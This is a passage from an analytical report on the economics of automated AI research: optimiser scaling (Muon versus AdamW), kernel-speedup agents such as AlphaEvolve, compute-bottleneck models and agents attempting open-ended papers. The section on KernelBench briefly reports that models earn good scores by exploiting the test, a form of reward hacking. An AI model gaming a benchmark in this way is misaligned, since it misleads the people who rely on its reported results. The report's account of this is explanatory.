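The newer evidence mostly contradicts that forecast. Khona and colleagues trained a 30-billion-weight model on 3 trillion tokens, using AdamW and Muon with the same batch size. Muon matched AdamW on coding and beat it on the other groups of tests, averaging 82.5 on math compared with AdamW's 79.7. On a 72-billion-weight model, where Muon used twice AdamW's batch size, Muon was 4.5 points ahead on coding but 3.3 points behind on math. The paper's claim that Muon consistently matches or beats AdamW is therefore slightly too strong.

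A large run spreads each batch across thousands of chips, so a bigger batch lets more chips work at once and can shorten the run. A test on a single chip would never show this benefit. AdamW got worse as Khona and colleagues increased the batch size, while Muon and SOAP held up with batches of up to 100 million tokens.

These results don't fully settle the question, because both of NVIDIA's models were mixtures of experts, while the forecast was for an ordinary model that uses all its weights for every token. Khona and colleagues also matched Muon's learning rate to AdamW's with a rule like Moonshot's, without the exhaustive tuning that Wen and colleagues recommend. Khona and colleagues found that SOAP slightly outperformed Muon, which fits the earlier finding about training on a lot of text.

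*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) measured how the saving changes with compute. It fitted this curve to each optimiser's results:

loss = A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, and the exponent α sets how quickly the loss falls as C grows. α was about 0.05 for both AdamW and Muon. Muon had a smaller A, so AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute to reach the same loss at any point in the range tested. Muon therefore used 35% less compute, with a transfer factor of about 1.

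| Study | Models | Muon's result against AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Compute-optimal scaling tests | 48% less compute |
| Wen and colleagues, 2025 | 0.1–1.2 billion weights | Saving falls from 20–30% to about 9% |
| *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction*, 2026 | Mixtures of experts, up to 6.7 billion weights | 35% less compute, steady with scale |
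| Khona and colleagues, 2026 | Mixtures of experts, 30 and 72 billion weights | As good or better on most tests |

The same curve helps explain why careful researchers get such different savings. With α at 0.05, lowering the loss by 1% takes about 22% more compute. If a slightly wrong learning rate raised AdamW's final loss by 1%, another optimiser would therefore look about 1.22 times faster than it is.

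A lower loss for the same amount of text also doesn't guarantee a shorter run. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on two language models and two image models. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 comparisons, but AdamW did better on the language models when compared by training time. The standard Muon code took up more than half of the training time, so Muon would have needed half as many steps as AdamW to keep up.

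For Muon, this problem gets smaller with scale. The extra arithmetic depends on the size of the matrices, not on the amount of text in a batch, so it becomes a tiny part of a step that processes millions of tokens. *Dion* (2025) cites an estimate of 0.5% extra computing for a model the size of Llama 3, with 405 billion weights. Existing software repeats some of the work on different chips, so the real figure would be higher. Khona and colleagues reduced the problem by giving each chip complete layers to update. A loop that scores changes by time on a small model could therefore reject an optimiser that would save time in a large run.

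*When Does Muon Actually Win?* also found that poor tuning hurt Muon more than AdamW. With only one randomly chosen group of settings, Muon's expected shortfall on the paper's validation measure was 13.7%, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. A quick test of a new optimiser can therefore understate its value, just as a weak baseline can overstate it.

Muon's advantage appears to be real at large scale, but smaller than the twofold speedup first claimed. The successful large runs are stronger evidence than a forecast from models with at most 1.2 billion weights. A company that had followed the forecast would have rejected Muon, and this is the main reason to pay for at least one larger test.

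### Gains that are hard to see on a small model

Some inventions become more valuable as compute grows. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied where the efficiency gains in language models between 2012 and 2023 came from. They removed modern components from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most components gave less than a twofold gain.

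The exception was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in order, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target loss, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the compute of a leading model in 2023, the efficiency gain from switching to an early transformer recipe was 352-fold.

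A further factor of 3.7 came from the Chinchilla rule. It replaced a rule from an influential 2020 OpenAI study, which had led developers to make their models too large and train them on too little text. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models in that study. The two rules give similar results for small models but diverge for large ones, so the rule based on small models was wrong for the most expensive runs.

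The rate of progress therefore depends on how much compute (the total number of calculations in the training run) a developer uses. The middle row below is an interpolation from Gundlach's later analysis of the speedrun.

| Training compute | Total efficiency gain, 2012–2023 | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ calculations | About 20-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 10¹⁸ calculations | About 155-fold | 1.6-fold |
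| 1.3 × 10²² calculations (large models in 2023) | About 3,360-fold | 2.1-fold |

If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a five-minute autoresearch test uses about 10¹⁷ calculations, which falls between the first two rows of the table. At that scale the transformer would still have looked clearly better than the LSTM, but a change with a weaker version of the same pattern could look worthless. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some algorithms do harm at small scale and help at large scale. A loop that keeps only changes that improve its score would discard both.

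Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with no more than 29 million weights, so their factor of 352 is an extrapolation across several orders of magnitude, and a small error in the LSTM's trend would change it a lot. The older *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted statistical models to published results, found that changes in how efficiency scales had contributed very little. Cunningham and colleagues seem to overstate the evidence when they write that the dependence on scale is now shown conclusively. But they reasonably infer that if new algorithms work well only with more compute, automated research could produce a sudden jump in algorithms without an equal jump in abilities until the compute arrived.

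Optimisers may be less affected. Gundlach and colleagues found that Adam's advantage over a much simpler optimiser stayed about the same across the sizes they tested. *NorMuon* (2025), which adds an adjustment to Muon, is a possible exception. Plain Muon needed 6% more steps to match it at 124 million weights and 15% more at 350 million. Results from two small sizes are not enough to show that the gain keeps growing.

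Gundlach found no invention in the speedrun whose value clearly grows with scale the way the transformer's did. The contest's gains looked similar on models with 124 million and 1.5 billion weights, and slightly larger on the smaller models. This is encouraging for cheap loops, at least up to 1.5 billion weights, but the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has warned that some of the tricks probably won't scale.

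The gains from different changes also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from the changes they tested, they got a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave a factor of only 7.9.

### Carrying settings from a small model to a large one

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) introduced μTransfer, a method for choosing a large model's settings. It changes how the initial weights and learning rates depend on model width, so that the best settings stay nearly the same as the model gets wider. A developer can then tune a small proxy model and copy its settings to the large one, instead of tuning the large one directly.

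A learning rate that suits a narrow layer can be too high for a wider one, because each output is a sum over the layer's inputs. With Adam, each weight moves by about the learning rate at every step. If a layer has 16 times as many inputs, 16 times as many of these small changes can add up in each output, so the same learning rate can change the output 16 times as much. μTransfer therefore divides the learning rate for such layers by 16. Without μTransfer, the developer would ordinarily have to find a new rate by trial and error.

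*Tensor Programs V* reports that tuning on a model with 40 million weights gave good settings for a 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3. The tuning cost 7% as much as pretraining the large model. That is cheap compared with repeating large runs, but at the same ratio, tuning for a $50 million run would cost $3.5 million. A company can spread that cost by reusing the settings for later models.

*MuCon* (2026), a modified version of Muon, extends the method. It uses rules called SpectralP to adjust its updates as a model gets wider or deeper, and rules called CompleteP for the parts that AdamW still handles. Other researchers have used the original rules with Muon on models of up to four billion weights.

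These methods remove one common cause of a low transfer factor, a badly chosen setting. They can't show that the optimiser itself is still better at the larger size, so a developer has to compare it with a baseline there.

### A sequence of checks

The cheapest way to check a gain is to start with small tests and pay for bigger ones only if the gain survives. The costs below assume 20 tokens per weight, the usual estimate of 6 calculations per weight per token, and the H100 speed and prices used earlier. The numbers of runs are illustrative.

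| Check | Model size | Runs | Cost of one run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tune the baseline and the new optimiser equally | 0.1 billion weights | 60 | $1.25–$2.50 | $75–$150 |
| Retune the settings that depend on scale | 0.3 billion | 40 | $11–$23 | $450–$900 |
| Confirm the predicted settings and fit the trend | 1 billion | 6 | $125–$250 | $750–$1,500 |
| Compare both in one larger run each | 10 billion | 2 | $12,500–$25,000 | $25,000–$50,000 |

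AdamW, or whatever optimiser the company uses now, should get as many tuning trials as the new one. Both need to train to the end of their schedules, because their loss curves can cross along the way. If the real run will use far more than 20 tokens per weight, at least one of the small tests should too, even though training on eight times as much text takes eight times as much compute.

Suppose the new optimiser saves 12% of compute at 0.1 billion weights, 10% at 0.3 billion and 8% at 1 billion. The saving falls by about 4 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, so if that trend continues, it will be 4% at 10 billion and nothing at 100 billion. If the saving in the 10-billion-weight run is 4%, the optimiser is worth using at that size but probably not for a 100-billion-weight model. If it is still 8%, the decline has stopped, and a company could reasonably risk using the optimiser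 in its large run. If training becomes unstable, as with SOAP, the engineers should look for a fault before giving up on the idea.

The last check accounts for about 95% of the cost. A company could put five candidates through the first three checks for $6,000 to $13,000 and run the larger comparison only on the best one. It may also already have a suitable AdamW run, which would halve the cost of that comparison. But a 10-billion-weight run of this kind costs about one three-thousandth as much as a $50 million run, so there is still some risk that the gain will not survive in the larger run.

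Small gains are also hard to detect this way. If the loss curve with an exponent of 0.05 applies, a 4% saving in compute lowers a loss of 2.6 by only about 0.005. A 1% saving lowers it by about 0.001, which is less than the 0.003 that Wen and colleagues required to count a change as an improvement. A single pair of large runs therefore can't confirm a typical 1% gain from a loop. The company has to test a batch of these gains together or rely on the trend from many smaller runs.

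## Speeding up kernels and training code

A faster kernel is much easier to check than a better optimiser. A kernel carries out one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices, and a faster version should give the same answer as the old one, apart from rounding. The model then learns the same things sooner, so nobody has to train a series of larger models to find out whether the gain holds at larger scale. Engineers can time the new kernel on the chips and matrix sizes used in production.

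However, the hardware limits the gain. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel already running at 50% of the chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

### AlphaEvolve

The best-known loop of this kind is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works:

1. An engineer marks the parts of the code that the agent may change and supplies a program that scores each version.
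2. AlphaEvolve takes an earlier version from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with other past versions and their scores.
3. A language model proposes edits. The fast Gemini 2.0 Flash supplies most of the ideas, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies an occasional better one.
4. The scoring program tests the new version on small, easy cases first, and only promising versions go on to harder ones.
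5. The new version goes into the database with its score, and the cycle starts again.

The database keeps a varied collection of programs as well as the best ones, so the loop can return to an idea that didn't work at first. Lion's search was also evolutionary, but it changed programs at random and generated at least 200,000 per search. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals because a language model writes them, so each test can use more compute. Novikov and colleagues consider around 100 compute-hours per version feasible, which would cost $150 to $300 on H100s, although timing a kernel takes a tiny fraction of that compute.

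AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for dividing up the work in a Gemini kernel that multiplies large matrices. These matrices don't fit in the chip's fastest memory, so the kernel processes them in tiles. Tiles that are too small waste time on moving data, and tiles that are too big don't fit in that memory. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve had no description of the hardware and relied on measured running times, yet its rule beat the one that human experts had designed.

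Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a 23% speedup in a kernel used to train Gemini, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The work took days of automated experiments instead of the weeks experts would have needed.

The two percentages differ so much because the kernel does only a small part of the work. If a kernel takes a share p of the training time and becomes s times as fast, then

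share of training time saved = p × (1 − 1/s)

With s = 1.23, the expression in brackets is about 0.19, so a 1% saving means the kernel took roughly 5% of training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have shortened Gemini's training by only about 5%.

On a run as expensive as GPT-4.5's, a 1% saving is worth about $4.3 million, with a range of $1.3 million to $12 million because that run's cost is uncertain. Google DeepMind's announcement doesn't give the cost of the search. Even if the search had cost $100,000 (an invented figure), by the break-even rule it would have paid for itself on any run costing more than $10 million.

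AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. By May 2025 Google had used the rule for over a year, recovering an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. That percentage is smaller than the gain in Gemini's training, but it applies to almost all of Google's computing. A 0.7% saving on a compute budget of $50 billion, about what OpenAI has committed to for 2026, would be worth $350 million a year.

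A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported much wider use. Google's engineers now regularly use the agent when designing TPU chips. In two days it found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, a task that had taken people months. Among customers, the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models, and Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, sped up both the training and the use of its molecular models about fourfold.

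Those gains are far larger than Gemini's 1%, probably because the customers' code had more room for improvement. The update has no new figure for Gemini's training time. All of these results come from Google, which also sells AlphaEvolve, and outsiders can't check the ones from its own data centres.

### What a $20 kernel is worth

In a 2025 study, METR tested an agent on KernelBench, a Stanford benchmark in which a model has to write faster kernels for pieces of PyTorch code. The agent cost about $20 per task and achieved an average speedup of 1.81 times. METR estimated that a kernel would pay for itself on any workload that uses more than about 27 H100-hours.

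Those numbers are consistent. A 1.81-fold speedup saves 45% of the running time, or about 12 hours out of 27. For 12 saved hours to recover $20, a chip-hour must cost about $1.65, which is near the bottom of the usual range. At $3 per chip-hour, the break-even point would fall from 27 hours to 15.

The estimate assumes that the code the agent rewrote takes up all of the workload's running time. If it took only 5%, as Gemini's kernel seems to have done, the saving would be 2.2% and the break-even point would rise to between 300 and 600 hours, which is still less than $1,000 of computing.

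Speedups reported on the original KernelBench deserve some caution, because a model can get a good score by exploiting the test. *KernelBench v0.1*, a revised version from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes common forms of this reward hacking. The lab also made its tests harder to exploit and published guidance on judging whether a claimed speedup makes sense.

Even a correct kernel may do little to speed up a real system. Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FastKernels*, built a benchmark from 47 kinds of model. On 11 of them, they compared kernels written by five agents with those in production software. The agents worked for 6,900 hours in total. Timed separately, their kernels were 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as the production versions. Inside complete models, the speedup was at most 1.25 times, and only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly without changes.

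A 1.6-fold speedup saves 37.5% of the time and a 1.25-fold speedup saves 20%, so the transfer factor was at most about 0.53. The loss comes partly from the arithmetic of small shares again and partly from kernels that don't work together, not from training a larger model. When Oliaro and colleagues switched on all of an agent's kernels at once, 37% of its winning versions of complete layers broke. When they had the agents rewrite the layers on top of finished lower-level kernels, the number of correct layers rose from 45 to 80. In models that run on several chips, a kernel that is 1.5 times as fast on one chip can still slow down the whole model.

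Testing kernels separately can also lead a company to choose the wrong agent. Claude Code did at least as well as a rival called KDA on separate kernels, but KDA scored three times as high in complete models. (The score combines speed with correctness and the range of models that still work.)

A kernel loop therefore avoids most transfer losses only if its test runs the real system, which takes more work than timing one kernel. *FastKernels* covers inference, where a trained model answers requests. Training also calculates gradients, so the results for training could differ.

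Repairing kernels could easily cost more than searching for them. If only one kernel in five worked without changes, METR's price of $20 per kernel would rise to $100 per working kernel, which is still less than the $150 cost of an hour of an engineer's time.

*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) tests six leading coding agents on 30 operations from production workloads. The agents reached at most about 10% of the chips' theoretical speed. They could write code well enough but lacked specialist knowledge. In a case study, an agent with a library of expert advice and reference kernels matched or beat hand-tuned production code. A company that already has hand-tuned kernels presumably starts much closer to the theoretical limit, so it has less to gain than the tenfold speedup that the 10% figure suggests.

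### A 52-fold speedup on one program

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a much larger speedup. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the original's correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

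This is good evidence that the models improved, since every model got the same task, and that they can now do better on this kind of problem than a person can in a working day. The comparison doesn't show how well a person would do in a month.

The figure of 52 is much weaker evidence of how fast Anthropic can train its models. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the speedup depends heavily on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement, and that it isn't a real-world training speedup. If a company's training code already uses half of the chip's capacity, kernel work can at most double its speed. On the NanoGPT speedrun, where contestants had already worked on the code for almost two years, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 gained only about 1.5%.

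Running the training code is also only one part of developing a model. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 10 of them spent running the code that the agent speeds up. Making that code 3 times as fast shortens the project to about 93 days, and making it 52 times as fast shortens it to about 90. The agent's score is more than 17 times higher in the second case, but the project finishes only about three days earlier.

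Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. Anthropic says it has already run into this limit, because its engineers now produce so much code with Claude's help that human code review has become a bottleneck.

### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues use a small model to show what this does to self-improvement. Suppose that training needs two processes and that their compute costs add up. A is the overall algorithmic efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Because efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed, the costs are 1/A₁ and 1/A₂, and

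1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI can improve only the second process. If A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, then 1/A is 1/2 + 1/2, so A is 1. Doubling A₂ to 4 gives 1/2 + 1/4, or 3/4, so A rises to 1.33. The table shows what happens if AI keeps doubling A₂ while A₁ stays at 2.

| A₂ | Overall efficiency A | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | – |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 8 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 16 | 1.78 | 11% |
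| 32 | 1.88 | 6% |
| No limit | 2.00 | – |

A can't go above 2 however good the second process becomes, because the first process still uses as much compute as before. The elasticity of A with respect to A₂ is A₁/(A₁ + A₂), which is also the second process's share of the compute still required. It starts at one half and falls to about 6% when A₂ reaches 32.

Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. For a while, better AI improves the second process, which makes training cheaper and leads to better AI. But as the second process becomes a small part of the total cost, improving it further hardly lowers that total, and progress stalls unless AI also starts to improve the first process. Someone who measured the feedback only at the start might miss this limit and conclude that it could keep accelerating forever.

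With kernels, the spurt can end even sooner, because the hardware also limits A₂. If the second process consists of kernels that already run at half the chip's capacity, A₂ can at most double, and A can't exceed 1.33.

Neither limit is permanent. In the last numbered row of the table, doubling A₁ from 2 to 4 would raise A from 1.88 to 3.56, so after one process has sped up a lot, the neglected one is a much better target. New chips also raise the hardware limit and usually need new kernels, which the loop can then tune. AlphaEvolve has also helped a little with chip design, by removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that Google then built into a TPU design.

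Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making inference faster, and less with new architectures. If they are right, the first rapid gains will come from work like kernel tuning, and measurements taken then will overstate how long the progress can last.

Optimisers escape part of this limit, because of how the costs combine:

training cost = number of steps × (cost of process 1 + cost of process 2)

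A faster kernel reduces one of the costs in the brackets. An optimiser that needs 10% fewer steps, at the same cost per step, saves 10% of the total, however that total is split between the two processes. The gains also multiply, so 10% fewer steps and 10% cheaper steps together save 19%. An engineer can calculate a kernel's maximum speed from the chip's specifications, but nobody knows the minimum number of steps needed to train a given model.

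## Deciding when the money belongs in a larger training run

Because nobody knows how few steps training could take, a cheap loop may always have something left to find. At some point, though, finding it costs more than it saves. By the break-even rule, the loop is the better choice as long as

price of the next 1% gain < 0.01 × t × C

where t is the transfer factor and C is the planned cost of the training that will use the gain. On a $50 million run with a transfer factor of 0.32, the figure for new optimisers worked out earlier, a 1% gain is worth $160,000. METR's price for the same gain from a person is $2,500. On a $500,000 run the gain is worth only $1,600, so a small developer would do better to train for longer.

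Four conditions favour the larger run: the loop has used up the easy gains, its gains don't transfer, the skill the company wants appears only at scale, or a larger model would be a much better researcher.

### When the easy gains run out

Suppose each attempt by an agent costs $10,000, the first gains 1.5%, as Opus 4.8 did on the speedrun, and each later attempt gains half as much as the one before. On the $50 million run, the first attempt is worth $240,000, the fifth $15,000 and the sixth $7,500, which is less than it costs. The company should therefore stop after five attempts, having spent $50,000.

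That leaves 99.9% of the budget. Cheap loops are worth running, but they can't use much money, so most of the budget goes into training. Before giving up on the search, the company should try a newer model or hire people.

### When small tests mislead

Poor transfer makes each gain smaller and also forces the company to run bigger tests. In the training-recipe experiments described earlier, agents kept about one change for every 27 trials. If the smallest reliable test costs a thousandth as much as the $50 million run, each trial costs $50,000 and each kept change costs $1.35 million. A change has to save more than 2.7% of the run's cost to pay for itself.

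If a reliable test costs a tenth as much as the run, finding a change to keep costs $135 million, almost three times the price of the run. The loop is then no longer cheap, and the company should put the money into training.

### Skills and algorithms that need scale

Many models of AI progress multiply algorithmic efficiency A by training compute T, so doubling either has the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms are useless without the compute to exploit them:

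capabilities = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 10, capabilities are 100. Doubling A changes nothing, because the smaller of the two numbers is still 10. Doubling T raises capabilities to 200, and doubling both raises them to 400.

The real relationship is probably somewhere in between. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, which supports the idea that algorithms need compute, and some apparent algorithmic progress may have come from compute. Gundlach and colleagues mention an older estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. A later correction for the tendency of efficient models to also be large may cut that figure by about a factor of ten.

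However, Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they were building large models. Developers have little reason to look for an algorithm that needs more compute than they have. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look harder for methods that work well at a fixed size, so past dependence on growing compute doesn't prove that progress would stop without it.

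For a particular skill, a company can measure models of several sizes and see whether the score rises smoothly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) did this for METR's time horizon, using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Within each family, the models share nearly the same algorithms but differ in training compute. The horizon rose roughly as a power of compute over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. Most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and two families are a small sample.

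If that pattern holds, results on small models are a useful guide to results on large ones, and a loop can use them. But if a skill scores zero on every small model, the loop can't tell which changes help. The company then needs a larger run or a test that detects partial success.

### A larger model as a better researcher

In the optimiser speedrun, the best run by the strongest model cut steps by 17%, compared with 11% for the runner-up. Suppose a company could turn the weaker model into the stronger one by spending an extra $50 million on training (an invented price). With a transfer factor of 0.32, the better search would save about 1.9% more on later training runs. The company would recover the $50 million if it spent more than about $2.6 billion on those runs.

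A company with OpenAI's computing budget would easily pass that mark. A small developer wouldn't, but it can pay another company by the token to use the stronger model.

The calculation leaves out what the larger model would earn from customers, which is usually the main reason to train it. The calculation also covers only one search. If the larger model were better at research, it could also improve data, kernels and post-training, given enough chips to run the experiments.

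### When researchers have to wait for chips

If a company runs ten times as many agents on the same chips, each agent gets a tenth of the compute for its experiments. This is the experimental-compute bottleneck: ideas pile up faster than the chips can test them. Economists describe how the two inputs combine with a production function:

R = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is the amount of useful research, K is experimental compute, and L is research labour by people or agents. The weight γ sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ percent more compute per unit of labour.

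The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, so extra labour can make up for scarce compute. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits output. At exactly 1, the formula becomes R = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

The table starts with one unit each of compute and labour, weighted equally, and one unit of research. Compute stays fixed while labour grows.

| σ | Type | Research with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
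|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Substitutes | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |
| 1 | Borderline | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.83 | Weak complements | 2.8 | 6 | 32 |
| 0.5 | Complements | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | Perfect complements | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even when inputs are complements, a lot of progress is possible if σ is close to 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a ρ of −0.2, which corresponds to the row for σ = 0.83, and finds that unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress about 30-fold. The difference between σ = 1 and σ = 0.83 hardly matters for next year's budget.

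Once labour has grown tenfold, a lower σ strengthens the case for spending on chips rather than agents. With σ at 0.5, doubling the chips would raise research by 83%, and doubling the agents would raise it by only 5%. With σ at 2.58, doubling the chips would raise it by 17%, and doubling the agents by 78%.

A shortage of experimental compute is a reason to buy more chips for experiments rather than enlarge the final run, which would compete for the same chips.

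### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the spending choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared wages with the price of compute and checked how much compute each company used per employee. Their data had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

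Their first version uses total research compute, as in the formula above, and gives a σ of 2.58. The second replaces compute with the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest model:

number of experiments = x × (research compute / training compute)

The factor x accounts for learning from smaller experiments. If researchers can predict the results of a full-sized run from tests a thousandth of its size, x is 1,000. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

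The results differ because chips became much cheaper relative to staff, while the largest models grew even faster. Companies bought far more compute per employee, which looks like substitution of compute for staff. But an experiment near the size of the largest model became more expensive relative to staff. When Whitfill and Wu count these experiments instead of raw compute, the same spending looks like complementarity.

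The second version seems closer to how research works, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumes the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and that the estimate could be badly wrong. The ratio does seem to change. At the Allen Institute for AI, development's share of compute rose from about half to 82% between model generations.

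The first estimate is unreliable too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just low enough to imply complements rather than substitutes. They still describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar. A company shouldn't base its budget on either number.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the borderline case, with σ equal to 1. They estimated that compute takes about two thirds of research spending, which makes the formula

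R = K^(2/3) × L^(1/3)

Ten times as much labour with the same chips would then produce only about 2.2 times as much research.

They also estimated the return to research, which is the percentage rise in software efficiency from 1% more research effort. At OpenAI after late 2022, compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while they put the growth in efficiency at threefold. Using continuous growth rates, the return is

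1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

If AI increases only the labour, the return falls to a third of that, about 0.3. A value above 1 would mean the feedback could speed up without more compute. Ho and Whitfill's other estimates, based on counts of published papers, had central values above 1 and very wide ranges, but dividing them by three brings them all below 1 too.

They acknowledge that OpenAI's inputs don't include the academic research it builds on, and that the assumption of steady progress may be wrong. They would rather run experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. The question is still open, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves the experimental-compute bottleneck to future research.

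Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Asking about ten times the researchers would be more informative. Under the formula used for the table, doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 1.5 when σ is 2.58 and by 1.3 when it is 0.5, a difference a manager could hardly detect. Ten times the researchers would multiply it by 4.6 and 1.8 respectively.

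### Better researchers can run smaller experiments

Whitfill and Wu themselves give the main reply to the bottleneck argument, which is that extra labour can go into designing experiments more carefully and choosing which ones to run, so the same chips produce more knowledge. In their second version, this raises x.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and labour grows tenfold. Research rises to 1.8, as in the table. If the researchers also learn to get three times as much information from each chip-hour, research rises to 4.6, the same as with easy substitution. Stronger agents in the optimiser speedrun did something like this by rationing their test runs.

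Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms have historically made experiments cheaper too, so a cheap loop can reduce the experiment costs that limit it. But the saving disappears if the company also uses the better algorithms to train a more ambitious model, because its experiments then have to become more ambitious as well.

Careful design can't replace every large test, as the mistaken forecast about Muon showed.

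### Questions without a ready-made score

All of this assumes the agent can tell whether a change helped. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when no simple score exists. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the structure and control of language models' personas, and the other was about detecting when data in a table differs from what a model has seen before.

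Agents running on Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper on each question, with $3,000 for model usage and additional credit for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical problem without help. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but the agents dropped them after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data, and never started over with a new approach. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after 5.

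Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, but its work still had many of the same problems. The agents lacked judgement, not money, so a bigger budget for the same loop would probably have produced a longer paper with the same faults.

The agents got feedback from their own AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the criticisms that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and making narrower claims. They couldn't tell from a rejection which of many possible changes would make a paper good, whereas in autoresearch a lower loss is enough to show that a change is worth keeping. The reviewer also only saw bad papers, so nobody knows whether it would have recognised a good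 one.

Two papers are too few to show how often agents would fail at such questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. They had also spent months on the original work, with far more GPU time than the agents had. The agents had to submit a paper whatever they found, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results.

A larger training run might produce an agent with better judgement, but Kirgis and colleagues didn't test that. They couldn't use Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in frontier AI research. They also don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended questions. Their results are a much better guide to choosing research directions than to tuning an optimiser in a loop, because tuning has a ready-made score. For open-ended work, the next few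 thousand dollars are probably best spent on an experienced researcher who chooses the question and stops bad projects early.

### If compute grows more slowly

A company can't always buy a larger run immediately. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that renting up to $30 million of GPUs involves almost no wait, while building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. A very large data centre with its power plant costs $10 billion to $30 billion and takes two to three years. During construction, the company can run cheap loops and use what they find to improve the large run.

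Slower growth in compute could also slow the loops. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, which METR lists among its own work on possible slowdowns, algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute. In the long run this gives

growth of horizon = s × (growth of training compute + k × growth of experimental compute)

Here s measures how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute, and k measures how strongly algorithmic efficiency responds to experiments. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

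Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. They would reach 80% reliability seven years later than on that trend. These dates are probably too late, because the forecast assumes that the length of tasks AI systems can complete initially doubles every seven months, and it has since grown faster than that.

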